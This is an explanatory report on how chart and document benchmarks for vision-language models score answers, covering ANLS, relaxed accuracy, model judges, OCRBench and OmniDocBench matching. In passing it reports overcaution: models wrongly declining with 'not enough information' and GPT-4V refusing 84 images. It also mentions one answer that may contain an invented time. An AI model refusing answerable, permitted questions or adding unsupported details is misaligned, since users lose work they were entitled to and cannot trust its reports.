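Thirteen computer scientists wrote all the questions without help from language models, because Tang and colleagues believed that model-generated questions had made earlier tests less varied. Each item took about 20 minutes to write and check. Questions had to have at least four possible answers, which limits lucky guesses. The writers also avoided asking for values that a reader could only estimate, which rules out questions like the one about the red route in March. A high ChartMuseum score therefore isn't evidence that a model can recover precise numbers from an unlabelled line.

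When ChartMuseum launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 63.0%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 38.5%. By comparison, Tang and colleagues found that scores on ChartQA clustered between 85% and 90%. They estimated that a difference between models on ChartMuseum had to be about three to four points to be statistically reliable. The top four models were within 2.1 points of each other, so even this harder test did not clearly rank them.

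People scored 93.0% on a sample of 100 questions, with each answer decided by a majority vote of three people. Individually, the six participants scored between 76% and 96%, with an average of about 91%. Voting gives people a small advantage over a model that answers once, but not nearly enough to explain the 30-point gap. On the visual questions in the sample, people got 56 of 57 right.

Models sometimes calculated answers that a person could see by looking at the chart. For the question "Which US city has the highest fraction of income used for rent?", the chart showed a blue bar for rent over an orange bar for income, and a person could see that New York's orange bar was almost completely covered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered New York, but by dividing rent by income for city after city. It could do this because the chart printed the amounts. When a chart leaves them out, a model using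 this approach has to estimate every value. Tang and colleagues found that the model had missed a simpler visual method in 16% of the Claude errors they examined.

Another question needed both kinds of reasoning: "How many tonnes of total plastic ever produced were recycled before being incinerated?" The chart showed flows of plastic as percentages of 8.3 billion tonnes. Six percent went to recycling, and 1% came back into use. Of the 59% that was thrown away, 55 percentage points had been used only once, so the other 4 had been recycled first. That leaves 6 − 1 − 4 = 1%, or 0.083 billion tonnes, that was incinerated after recycling. OpenAI's o3 overlooked the 4% and answered about 0.4 billion tonnes.

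Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both replied that the chart did not contain enough information. That reply is always wrong on ChartMuseum, which excludes unanswerable questions, but it would be correct for almost a fifth of the questions on ChartQAPro. A model that too readily declines to answer therefore loses more on ChartMuseum.

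## How short answers are marked right or wrong

Each benchmark compares a model's short answer, such as "1984" or "Austria and Chile", with a reference answer. DocVQA and InfographicVQA give credit for similar spelling, ChartQA accepts numbers that are close enough, and CharXiv uses a language model to judge the answer. Under any of these rules, a model can lose credit for a correct answer or gain it for a wrong one. Because a leading model makes few real mistakes, correct answers that lost credit can be a large share of its recorded errors.

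### ANLS: credit for similar spelling

ANLS comes from *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ST-VQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs. The calculation starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives the normalized distance, NL, which runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings with nothing in common. The credit s for an answer is then:

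- s = 1 − NL, if NL is below 0.5
- s = 0, if NL is 0.5 or more

If a question has several reference answers, the program compares the model's answer with each and keeps the highest credit. ANLS is the average over all N questions:

ANLS = (1/N) × Σ (highest s for each question)

Biten and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, reasoning that an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text, not a misreading of the right one. One of their systems read the brand name "bongard" as "zbongard", which has one wrong character in eight and scores 0.875. But the cut-off is abrupt. Another system answered "purple" where the reference was "purple route", leaving out six of twelve characters, so NL is exactly 0.5 and the answer scores zero. Answering "d'armes" for the street name "place d'armes" leaves out six of thirteen and scores 0.54.

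The formula compares spelling regardless of meaning. If the reference is "1984" and the model answers "1934", one character in four is wrong, so the answer scores 0.75 even though the date is off by 50 years. If the model answers "The answer is 1984", the fourteen extra characters raise NL to about 0.78, and the answer scores 0.

The choice between ANLS and exact matching can also change how systems rank. In one of Biten and colleagues' tests, a text recogniser that ignored the question scored an ANLS of 0.145 and matched 8.89% of the answers exactly, while a question-answering model with added text retrieval scored 0.135 and 10.46%. The recogniser had the higher ANLS because it earned more partial credit for near misses. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) also points out that a higher ANLS doesn't have to mean more exact answers.

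### Relaxed accuracy: a 5% tolerance for numbers

Under ChartQA's rule, called relaxed accuracy, a numeric answer is correct if it differs from the reference by at most 5% of the reference value. Any other answer must match the reference exactly. ChartQA took the tolerance from PlotQA, an earlier chart benchmark. ChartQA's systems first converted a chart into a data table, and the tolerance allowed for small errors in that conversion.

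The 5% tolerance works well for estimates. On the tram chart, the red route carried 41 thousand passengers in March, and the rule accepts anything from 38.95 to 43.05, which includes the 40, 41 or 42 that a careful reader might estimate. But it also accepts 60 for June, even though the chart prints 62 beside the point.

The permitted error is 5% of the reference answer, however hard the point is to read on the chart's axis. On an axis from −10 to 10, a model may misread a value of 10 by 0.5, but it has to read a value of 0.5 to within 0.025, which is too fine to read by eye. The formula would divide by zero when the reference is zero, and *Keep Images in Sight* requires an exact match in that case. Small counts also have to be exact in practice. The *ChartQA* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool that runs benchmarks, includes a question about the number of foods in a bar graph.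 The reference is 14, so 13 and 15 are both more than 5% out.

The 5 per cent tolerance is too loose for years. Five per cent of 2019 is about 101, so if the reference answer is 2019, the rule accepts every year from 1919 to 2119. One ChartQA question asks in which year opinions on Brazil's economy diverged most, and the reference answer is 2015. Applied literally, the rule gives full credit for any year on the chart, whether or not the model compared the lines.

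### How ChartQAPro changed the rule

Masry and colleagues fixed this in ChartQAPro by requiring an exact match for years. They also require an exact match for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, keep the 5% tolerance for other numbers, and use ANLS for text. The table applies the three published rules, as written, to six answers.

| Reference | Model's answer | Acceptable to a person? | ANLS | ChartQA | ChartQAPro |
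|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (year) | 1934 | No | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 (year) | 2010 | No | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 (estimate) | 42 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | Females | Yes | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 7 | seven | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May 3, 2006 | Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChartQAPro's rule gives the best result in the first four rows but does no better than the other rules in the last two. Text answers can earn partial credit, so a ChartQAPro "accuracy" of 55.8% isn't exactly the share of questions a model answered correctly.

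If an answer is a list, the program compares each item with the reference item in the same position and averages the credits. A model that gives the right items in a different order can therefore lose points. *MosaicDoc* (2025), a bilingual document benchmark, avoids this by using the pairing that gives the highest total. It also adjusts the edit distance so that small differences in formatting don't count.

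Testers try to prevent failures like those in the last two rows by telling models how to answer. ChartQAPro's prompts ask for a single word, number or phrase without units, and EvalScope's ask for a last line that begins "ANSWER:". *Keep Images in Sight* uses a program to extract the final answer from a longer response before applying the rule. Instructions help only if the model follows them. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a small open model, scored 11.1% on ChartQAPro when told to give only the answer and 25.4% when told to reason first. Masry and colleagues found that it often wrote out its reasoning even when told to give only the answer, so some of the gap reflects how well the model followed instructions rather than how well it read charts.

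### CharXiv's model judge

Wang and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to mark CharXiv answers. For each reasoning question, they give it the question, the reference answer, the tested model's full response, marking rules for that type of answer and two worked examples. GPT-4o extracts the final answer and scores it 0 or 1. It marks descriptive questions in batches, usually of five responses to the same template. It doesn't receive the chart for either type of question.

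The rules accept different wordings of the same answer. "Moving up then down" matches "increasing then decreasing", and "There is no title" matches "Not Applicable". A reasoning answer with several terms may give them in any order, but a list of legend labels must follow the order in the chart. An answer is marked wrong if even a small difference changes its meaning, so "ACC" doesn't match "ACC+".

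In CharXiv, a numerical answer must have exactly the same value as the reference answer. GPT-4o, as the grader, should accept 1.5e3 for 1500, but not 0.012 for 0.01. This rule is stricter than ChartQA's, which is reasonable because CharXiv's questions ask for a number printed on the chart, an integer, or a value to a stated number of decimal places.

### An audit of 37,000 rejected answers

The worked examples show how string rules fail but not how often. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (VQA stands for visual question answering), Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the rules reject correct answers, which is one half of the problem. They tested six models on six benchmarks with more than 41,000 questions, counting ChartQA's human-written and machine-written questions as separate benchmarks.

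The four open models (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision), which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered every question. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered samples of 500 questions from each of the two photograph benchmarks, ST-VQA and TextVQA, and 200 from each of the others. All six were told to answer with a single word or phrase.

The official rules rejected 37,033 answers. Ye and colleagues gave each one to DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, with the question and the reference answers, and asked whether the rejected answer meant the same as a reference. People reviewed 570 of the cases to check the model's judgments. The reviewers agreed with 97.6% of the model's acceptances, and the model had accepted 95.5% of the answers the reviewers considered acceptable.

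A second judge from another company, Moonshot, repeated the whole audit. It accepted 33.7% of the rejected answers, compared with 31.5% for DeepSeek, and the two ranked the benchmarks almost identically by rate of false rejection. But they disagreed on 10.5% of individual answers, or nearly 3,900, so the totals are more reliable than any single verdict.

The table gives the results for the four open models.

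| Benchmark | Rejected answers judged acceptable | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28–48% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA | 21–32% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA | 19–46% | 2.4 points |
| InfographicVQA | 7–9% | 2.5 points |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7–14% | 2.8 points |
| ChartQA, machine-written | 0–4% | 0.2 points |

The ST-VQA figures probably make that benchmark's own scoring rule look worse than it is. In Ye and colleagues' opening example, a model answers "Air France", the reference is "Airfrance", and the answer is officially marked wrong. ANLS, which Biten and colleagues designed for ST-VQA, would give that answer 0.9, so Ye and colleagues seem to have used exact matching there.

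DocVQA's result matters more for comparing current models because scores on it are already high. Scores rose by 2.4 points on average, with increases ranging from 1.4 points for InternVL3 to 2.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2. This difference moved Llama from 1.4 points behind InternVL3 to 0.2 points ahead. That was the only change of order on DocVQA, and TextVQA also had one. Ye and colleagues point out that the average rise on DocVQA is larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models, 0.5 points, but that comparison is slightly misleading because an equal rise for every model would leave the gaps unchanged.

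### Nine errors by GPT-5.4

In the study, GPT-5.4's DocVQA score rose from 95.5% to 99.0% after the audit. The sample had 200 questions, so the original score meant that nine answers had been rejected. The judge accepted seven of those nine (78%).

Nine cases are too few for a precise percentage. The 95% Wilson interval for seven out of nine is about 45% to 94%. The 99.0% accuracy is also uncertain, since two errors in 200 give an interval of about 96.4% to 99.7%. Ye and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.0 to 6.0 points for the 3.5-point rise. The result is good evidence that false rejections make up a substantial part of a strong model's DocVQA errors, but it can't show that GPT-5.4 reads DocVQA's pages almost perfectly.

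The 95.5% also isn't directly comparable with a leaderboard ANLS of 0.955. The study seems to have converted each answer's ANLS score to right or wrong, because the published figures fit a count of whole questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results need more caution because its rows for DocVQA and for the machine-written half of ChartQA are identical. In both, the score rises 3.5 points, from 88.5% before the audit to 92.0% after it, and 30.4% of the answers first marked wrong are accepted. Both samples had 200 questions, so the match could be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying mistake. The ChartQA row is more doubtful, since none of the open models gained more than 0.5 points on that half. It also accounts for most of the closed models' average rise of 2.2 points there.

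### What the audit could not check

The judge never received the images, so it could not check details that a model added to the reference answer. It also could not detect errors in the reference itself, a separate problem that needs people to look at the page. In the last row of the earlier table, which comes from this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the meeting date correctly and added a weekday and a time. The judge and the human reviewers accepted the answer, but the text alone did not show whether 9:00 a.m. was on the page or the model had invented it. Another answer gave the name of a medicine as "SEPTRA Suspension" where the reference was "SEPTRA", and whether the extra word is right depends on the label.

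The judge also reviewed only the answers that the official rules had rejected, so its corrections could raise a score but never lower it. A model that answered 2010 for 2019 on ChartQA kept its point under the 5% rule. The near-zero correction on the machine-written half therefore shows that the rule rarely rejects correct answers there, but not how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Which answers the string rules reject

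Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by the form of the expected answer. The percentages combine the four open models and all six benchmarks.

| Answer type | Examples | Rejected answers judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Numbers, dates, yes or no | 21.1% |
| Readout | Names and other text copied from the image | 36.4% |
| Identifier | Room numbers, product codes | 21.4% |
| Multi-span | Lists and answers with several parts | 39.2% |

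Names and lists can be phrased in many more ways than numbers can. For instance, "Austria and Chile" was marked wrong because the reference listed the two countries separately. About 86% of the questions in ChartQA's machine-written half have scalar answers, compared with 26% in DocVQA, which helps explain why the corrections differ so much.

The four answer types are less useful than the study's summary suggests. About 42% of the questions fit none of them. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues also compare three ways of predicting which rejected answers the judge would accept, all of them weak. The name of the benchmark explained 5.0% of the variation, a split between numbers and text 3.3%, and the answer types 2.4%.

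### Harmless changes to the prompt

Ye and colleagues also tried seven prompt variants that should make no difference to a person. Five reworded the request for a short answer, and two changed the text around the question. They counted flips, meaning questions whose official mark changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The table gives averages over the seven variants for two of the open models, with the change in overall score in brackets.

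| Benchmark | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 6.3% (−2.4 points) | 2.9% (+0.3) |
| TextVQA | 6.7% (−2.6) | 3.7% (+0.6) |
| DocVQA | 20.4% (−16.8) | 8.5% (−6.8) |
| InfographicVQA | 29.4% (−14.8) | 15.7% (−8.8) |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7.1% (−1.5) | 5.4% (−1.5) |
| ChartQA, machine-written | 3.1% (−1.3) | 1.8% (−0.5) |

The range is therefore 1.8% to 29.4%, although the study's introduction gives 6% to 23%. Most of the DocVQA flips were from right to wrong. For Gemma 3, the two figures imply that about 19% of answers went from right to wrong and about 2% from wrong to right. If the variants had only added random noise, these percentages would have been closer.

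The effect was even larger for Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 88.8% on DocVQA when the prompt ended with a request for "only the final short answer" and 39.1% when the prompt began by telling it to look at the image and provide "a brief, exact answer". Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to long-winded responses, so the model presumably read the pages about as well both times.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Some of the study's older result files lacked part of the list of accepted answers. After the researchers restored the missing answers, the average drop from rewording the request shrank from 6.7 points to 2.8, and changing the surrounding text raised scores by 0.5 points. Another table, which groups results by answer type, still shows drops of about 10 to 12 points after the correction. Newer models may also follow such instructions more consistently than the small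 open models tested, but the study didn't run the variants on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The safest conclusion is that two DocVQA scores are comparable only if the testers used the same prompt.

### The case for model judges

A judge can accept "seven" for "7" even if no one anticipated that answer. Simpler fixes to string matching tend to create new errors. One common fix is to accept any response that contains the reference answer, but *MemLens* (2026), a test of models' long-term memory, warns that this inflates scores when a model mentions the right string in its reasoning and then gives a different answer. The problem is worse when the reference answer is short. The most common answer in DocVQA is "2", which Mathew and colleagues note also occurs inside "2020".

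Comparisons with human marking also favour model judges. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, compared several automatic scores with human verdicts. On questions about images, agreement with the human verdicts fell substantially for every method except a model judge. The judge in *MemLens* matched the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 answers.

Both studies also found systematic mistakes. In *CUS-QA*, the judge tended to get the same questions wrong whichever model it was marking. Such mistakes distort comparisons between models less than random ones would, but they don't average out of the score. The *MemLens* judge was too lenient on answers of one to three words, and the researchers had to correct for it. This is a particular concern for document and chart tests, where most answers are about that long.

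### The case for fixed string rules

A string rule always gives the same answer the same mark. A judge model's marks can change when its developer updates it or a tester replaces it with another model, a problem known as judge drift. The tested model's score may then rise even though its answers are no better.

CharXiv, whose original judge was GPT-4o, may soon face this problem. An October 2026 thread title on the OpenAI community forum gives 14 January 2027 as GPT-4o's shutdown date, but a user wrote it, so the date is not official. According to OpenAI's schedule of model retirements, a model stops accepting requests through the company's standard interface once it reaches its shutdown date. After GPT-4o shuts down, testers will have to mark new models with a different judge, and nobody will be able to re-mark the old responses with GPT-4o through that interface.

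Testers mark CharXiv answers in more than one way. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a database with results for 37 models on CharXiv's 1,000 validation charts. It uses GPT-4o to mark the descriptive questions but exact matching for the reasoning questions, a method Wang and colleagues had decided against. Its reasoning scores are therefore not comparable with those in the original paper.

Fixed rules are also cheaper. Marking one model on CharXiv's validation set takes 1,000 requests to the judge for the reasoning questions and about 800 for the descriptive ones. A developer that compares dozens of versions during training pays for these requests for every version. Ye and colleagues used an improved set of string rules to re-mark 166,731 answers in about 45 seconds on an 80-core computer.

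Together, those improved rules raised official scores by 1.34 points on average. Removing wrappers such as "The answer is" from the models' outputs raised them by 0.26 points on its own. Accepting more forms of the reference answers raised them by 1.06, and a benchmark's makers could make that change once for everyone. But the combined rules recovered only 17% of the answers that the judge had accepted. The rest often involved paraphrases or alternative names, which are hard to anticipate in a rule.

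Testers can use more than one method. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) reports both the official score and a model judge's score for each benchmark. The official score keeps results comparable with earlier work, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that a model is losing points for its phrasing. Ye and colleagues similarly recommend using a judge to check the official score rather than replace it. The judge would have to mark every response to catch both wrong answers that the string rule accepts and correct answers that it rejects.

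## Reading text and transcribing whole pages: OCRBench and OmniDocBench

A model can give the correct total for an invoice and still misread the address, the invoice number and half the rows in the table. Short questions rarely expose such mistakes because each one covers only a few words. OCRBench and its successors test more by combining many kinds of reading task, while OmniDocBench requires a transcription of the whole page. Both approaches require combining results on very different tasks into a single score. On OmniDocBench, the scoring program must also match each part of a model's output to the corresponding part of the page.

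### OCRBench: one point per question

*OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines 1,000 questions from older datasets and awards one point for each correct answer. The table shows the mix of tasks and the scores of the two best models in the study, early versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

| Task | Questions | Gemini | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a word or a string of digits | 300 | 215 | 167 |
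| Answer questions about text in photographs and on book covers | 200 | 174 | 163 |
| Answer questions about documents and charts | 200 | 128 | 146 |
| Find named fields on receipts, forms and nutrition labels | 200 | 134 | 160 |
| Transcribe handwritten formulas | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 659 | 645 |

OCRBench takes its document and chart questions in equal parts from DocVQA, InfographicVQA and the two halves of ChartQA, so it is not fully independent of those tests. Liu and colleagues checked all 1,000 reference answers by hand, corrected the wrong ones and added acceptable alternatives.

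An answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's output, so extra explanation is not penalized. To reduce accidental matches, Liu and colleagues dropped questions whose reference answers had fewer than four characters. A correct reading can still be marked wrong, as when Gemini repeatedly wrote the date "02/02/2018" as "2 February 2018", which does not contain the reference string.

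Gemini's total is 14 points higher than GPT-4V's, but GPT-4V scored 44 points more on the two tasks closest to office work, answering questions about documents and extracting named fields. GPT-4V refused to respond to 84 of the images, which Liu and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's safety rules. If those refusals scored zero, GPT-4V lost up to 84 points to them, six times the gap between the models. An older open model, LLaVAR, read 186 of the 300 words and digit strings, more than GPT-4V, but found only 13 of the 200 named fields.

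Even plain word recognition tests more than reading, because a model can guess an unclear word from its knowledge of the language. To measure how much models rely on guessing, Liu and colleagues made 3,000 images of dictionary words and 3,000 of the same words with their letters shuffled. Accuracy was an average of 57 percentage points lower on the shuffled words across the general-purpose models, compared with 4.6 points for a specialised text recogniser. One model could read "Message" but not "egaesMs". Newer models may rely less on guessing, but the difference between reading and guessing still matters to anyone who needs part numbers or account codes. OCRBench has 50 questions with meaningless strings, so a model that failed all of them would lose only 5% of the total score.

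### OCRBench v2: eight abilities with equal weight

*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the test to 10,000 questions, 7,400 in English and 2,600 in Chinese. It draws on 81 datasets and some private material, and its images cover 31 scenarios, including receipts, shop signs, phone screenshots and chemical formulas. Its 23 tasks fall into eight groups. The table gives the English scores of two leading 2024 models.

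| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Transcribe a word, a marked region or a page | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| Referring | Give the position of a piece of text | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| Spotting | Give the position and wording of all the text | 0 | 1.3 |
| Extraction | Return named fields with their values | 77.5 | 56.6 |
| Parsing | Convert a table, chart or page into structured text | 36.3 | 37.8 |
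| Calculation | Solve a maths problem in an image, or count words | 43.4 | 40.8 |
| Understanding | Answer a question from text in the image | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | Draw an inference or use outside knowledge | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| Average | | 46.5 | 45.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on six of the eight abilities but has a lower average because it scored 20.9 points lower on extraction. On a private test set of 1,500 new images, the extraction gap is only 0.5 points, with GPT-4o at 87.4 and Claude at 86.9. The public gap is therefore probably due more to the particular datasets or the required output format than to a general weakness at finding fields.

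The average also combines different kinds of score. For answers of fewer than five words, Fu and colleagues check whether the output contains the reference answer, and for longer ones they use ANLS. Counting questions give partial credit, so a model that counts 8 words where there are 10 scores 0.8. For positions, the score is the area where the model's box and the reference box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. This measure is demanding. On questions that asked for both an answer and its position, the open model InternVL3-14B answered 78.3% correctly but scored only 12.9% for its boxes. A score of 60 for recognition is therefore a very different achievement from a score of 60 for referring, although each category counts for an eighth of the total.

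OCRBench v2 averages Chinese results separately, over five abilities that exclude referring, spotting and calculation. GPT-4o has four scores, one for each language on the public and private test sets, ranging from 32.2 on the public Chinese questions to 47.6 on the private English ones. A score quoted without its language and test set is therefore hard to interpret.

### CC-OCR v2: scores for five operations

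More recent models also differ greatly in which operations they do well. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 7,093 samples in *CC-OCR v2* and scored five operations separately, including grounding, which means marking the region of the page where a piece of information appears.

| Model | Recognition | Parsing | Grounding | Extraction | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
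| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92.9 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 87.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 66.5 | 37.1 | 69.4 | 84.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 63.7 | 41.2 | 63.5 | 78.6 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 2.6 | 67.1 | 86.8 | 60.9 |

The average for Claude Opus 4.8 is recalculated here because the published table gives 65.39, which is the model's parsing score and looks like a copying mistake. That figure would put Claude ahead of GPT-5.5, but the recalculated average puts it behind.

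Grounding scores account for much of this ranking. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 78.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus 78.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 would lead GPT-5.5 by more than five points. Grounding matters to an auditor who has to trace every figure back to its place on the page, but not to a firm that only wants searchable text. Very low grounding scores may partly reflect mismatched coordinate formats. Developers train models on different conventions, so Fu and colleagues specified a common scale in their prompts. Many of the CC-OCR v2 researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models that lead the table.

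### What the makers of OmniDocBench annotated

Most of OCRBench's questions have short answers, whereas document parsing requires transcribing everything on the page in a usable order. The standard test is *OmniDocBench*. Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) built it by gathering more than 200,000 PDF files, using software to pick 6,000 pages that looked different from one another, and narrowing these down to 981. The pages are in English and Chinese and cover nine types: books, textbooks, exam papers, academic papers, financial reports, slides, magazines, newspapers and handwritten notes.

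To make each page's reference, annotators drew a box around every block, such as a title, paragraph, table or picture, and gave it one of 19 categories. They numbered the blocks in reading order, except for headers, footers and page notes, and linked captions to their tables and figures. They recorded formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and tables in both LaTeX and HTML.

Software produced the first draft of these annotations, and people corrected it. Three researchers then repaired any formulas and tables whose code would not display. This step does not catch a formula that displays without errors but contains the wrong symbol.

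A model usually returns the page as Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables. The scoring program extracts tables, displayed formulas and code in a fixed order, then splits the remaining text into paragraphs at blank lines. Formulas inside a sentence stay in the text because models write them in too many ways to extract reliably.

### Separate measures for text, tables and formulas

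For text, the program uses the normalized edit distance (NED), where lower is better. NED is the same as NL in the ANLS formula, but without the cut-off at 0.5. One wrong digit in the invoice total gives a distance of 0.11 if the total stands alone, but adds only about 0.001 in a block of 900 characters. A transcription can therefore get a near-perfect text score even if an important amount is wrong.

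Tables need a measure that takes account of rows and columns. Tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS) treats a table as a tree, with the table at the top, rows below it and cells below the rows:

TEDS = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

If the invoice's table has four jobs, each with a description and a price, a simple version of the tree has 13 nodes: one table, four rows and eight cells. A model that leaves out one job omits a row and two cells, so its TEDS is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77. In the usual implementation, wrong text in a cell counts as only a fraction of an edit, depending on how many characters differ. Misreading a price of "450.00" as "460.00" therefore lowers the score only to 0.99.

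Comparing the LaTeX code of two formulas can be unfair, because different code can print the same formula. For example, "x^2" and "x^{2}" look identical when printed but differ by two characters. Character detection matching (CDM) avoids this by turning both formulas into images and checking whether the same symbols appear in the same places. The score combines the share of the model's symbols that are correct with the share of the reference symbols that the model produced.

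The first edition's overall score was the average of four edit distances, for text, formulas, tables and reading order. The later formula appears in a report by the benchmark's maintainers, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU2.5-Pro*:

Overall = (100 × (1 − text NED) + table TEDS + formula CDM) ÷ 3

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a text distance of 0.114, which converts to a score of 88.6. Averaging that with its TEDS of 82.95 and CDM of 88.00 gives 86.5.

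OmniDocBench's overall score gives text, tables and formulas equal weight, however often they occur. The first edition had 428 tables and nearly 16,000 paragraphs, so a model that improves only on tables can raise its overall score a lot. Reading order no longer counts directly towards that score. Youtu-Parsing, a specialised parser, had the best reading-order score in the maintainers' comparison but came fifth overall. For someone converting newspapers or two-column reports, a jumbled order could matter more than a few wrong table cells.

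### Matching a model's blocks to the reference

Before applying these measures, the program must choose which pieces to compare. The original method first calculated the edit distance between every predicted paragraph and every reference paragraph, and paired those that were similar enough. For the rest, it checked whether one string was contained in another. If so, it joined neighbouring paragraphs for as long as the match kept improving.

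This reduced the effect of different paragraph breaks but did not remove it. According to Wang, He and colleagues, version 1.5 still matched elements one to one at a fixed level of detail, and so penalised correct output that a model had divided differently from the annotators. Take a derivation on three lines:

(a + b)² = (a + b)(a + b)
= a² + ab + ba + b²
= a² + 2ab + b²

Suppose the annotators recorded it as one block and a model transcribes every symbol correctly but returns each line as a separate block. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each line takes 20 characters of code and that the program uses edit distance:

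1. The program compares the 60-character reference block with each of the model's three blocks.
2. It can pair the reference with only one of them. That block lacks 40 of the 60 characters, so the distance is 0.67 and the credit is 0.33.
3. The other two blocks have no partner. If the program counts each as an error worth zero, the average credit is 0.11.

The printed result would be identical to the original. Wang, He and colleagues report that scores in real cases of this kind fell from full marks to nearly zero. Dense text caused similar trouble, especially when a model presented it as a table. The program then removed the table before matching the text, so it had nothing left to compare with the reference and gave no credit.

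### From version 1.5 to version 1.6

OmniDocBench version 1.5 had 1,355 pages. In April 2026, the maintainers released version 1.6, with 1,651 pages and a new matching procedure called multi-granularity adaptive matching. This procedure leaves the reference unchanged and tries different ways of dividing the model's output.

The program first finds the best one-to-one pairing of the blocks as the model produced them. It then splits the model's formulas at every line break and pairs them again. Finally, it tries every way of joining neighbouring pieces. It keeps whichever result scores highest. Three lines can be grouped in four ways: all separate, the first two together, the last two together, or all in one block. In the example, joining all three reproduces the reference and earns full credit. Because each pair of neighbours can be either joined or left separate, n pieces have 2ⁿ⁻¹ groupings,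 or 512 for ten lines. The program applies the same method to text, after converting any text that the model presented as a table back into plain text.

The maintainers also added 296 hard pages with nested tables, dense formulas or unusual layouts. To find them, they ran three parsers on a large collection of documents, labelled material as hard when all three gave clearly different results, and chose pages from that material. Professional annotators wrote and cross-checked the references. The original 1,355 pages still have a separate score, but it is not directly comparable with scores from version 1.5 because the matching has changed.

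The maintainers published these changes in the report that introduced their own parser, MinerU2.5-Pro, which came first on the new version. They kept the 296 pages out of its training data, but they trained it on 192,000 other samples that the same sorting procedure had labelled as hard, and used edit distance, TEDS and CDM as rewards in the final stage of training. The parser was therefore unusually well prepared for both the new pages and the scoring rules. A competitor, GLM-OCR, scored 0.07 points higher on the original pages, so MinerU2.5-Pro came first only because of the hard pages. Alibaba's *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) later reported a higher overall score, 96.58, for the company's own parser.

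### olmOCR-Bench: pass-or-fail checks

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to check particular facts about the output. olmOCR-Bench runs 7,010 such tests on 1,403 English pages, about five per page. Each test applies a fixed rule that the output either passes or fails. For the invoice, one test might require the string "$1,284.50" to appear, another might require the firm's address to come before the table, and a third might require "$94.50" to be in the same row as "Sales tax". How a model divides its output into blocks has little effect on the result, and a failed test identifies a specific mistake. INF Team's *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its own parser a score of 87.6%, which is roughly the share of tests it passed.

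These tests can detect only the errors that someone thought to check for. A model could pass all three invoice tests while misreading the telephone number or adding a fifth job that the firm never did. Edit distance would register both mistakes, if only slightly. Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, also point out that such tests are biased because the model that generates them from the page can write tests only about text it was able to read. The hardest pages therefore end up with fewer and easier tests, although users most need to know how parsers differ on those pages.

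### RankShift: how scoring choices change the ranking

Afolabi and Lee's main experiment measured how much OmniDocBench rankings depend on the scoring method. They collected the outputs of 16 models: 12 specialised document models, a traditional pipeline (Docling), and three general-purpose models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash). They scored the outputs on the 1,355 pages of version 1.5 in six ways, combining three matching methods with two reference formats.

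The matching methods were version 1.6's adaptive matching, simple one-to-one matching, and no matching, which treats each page as one long string. The reference formats were the original annotations, stored block by block in JSON, and a Markdown version made from them. In a separate comparison, Afolabi and Lee kept adaptive matching and the JSON reference but replaced edit distance with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, or METEOR, which matches individual words and penalises differences in their order.

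They compared rankings mainly with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.33 means about 80 pairs are in the same order and 40 are reversed. The mean for changes of matching method is this report's own calculation from the six published values.

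| What differed between the rankings | Mean tau | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reference format, with block-level matching | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Reference format, with each page as one string | 0.77 | one comparison |
| Matching method, with the same reference format | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| Type of page | 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
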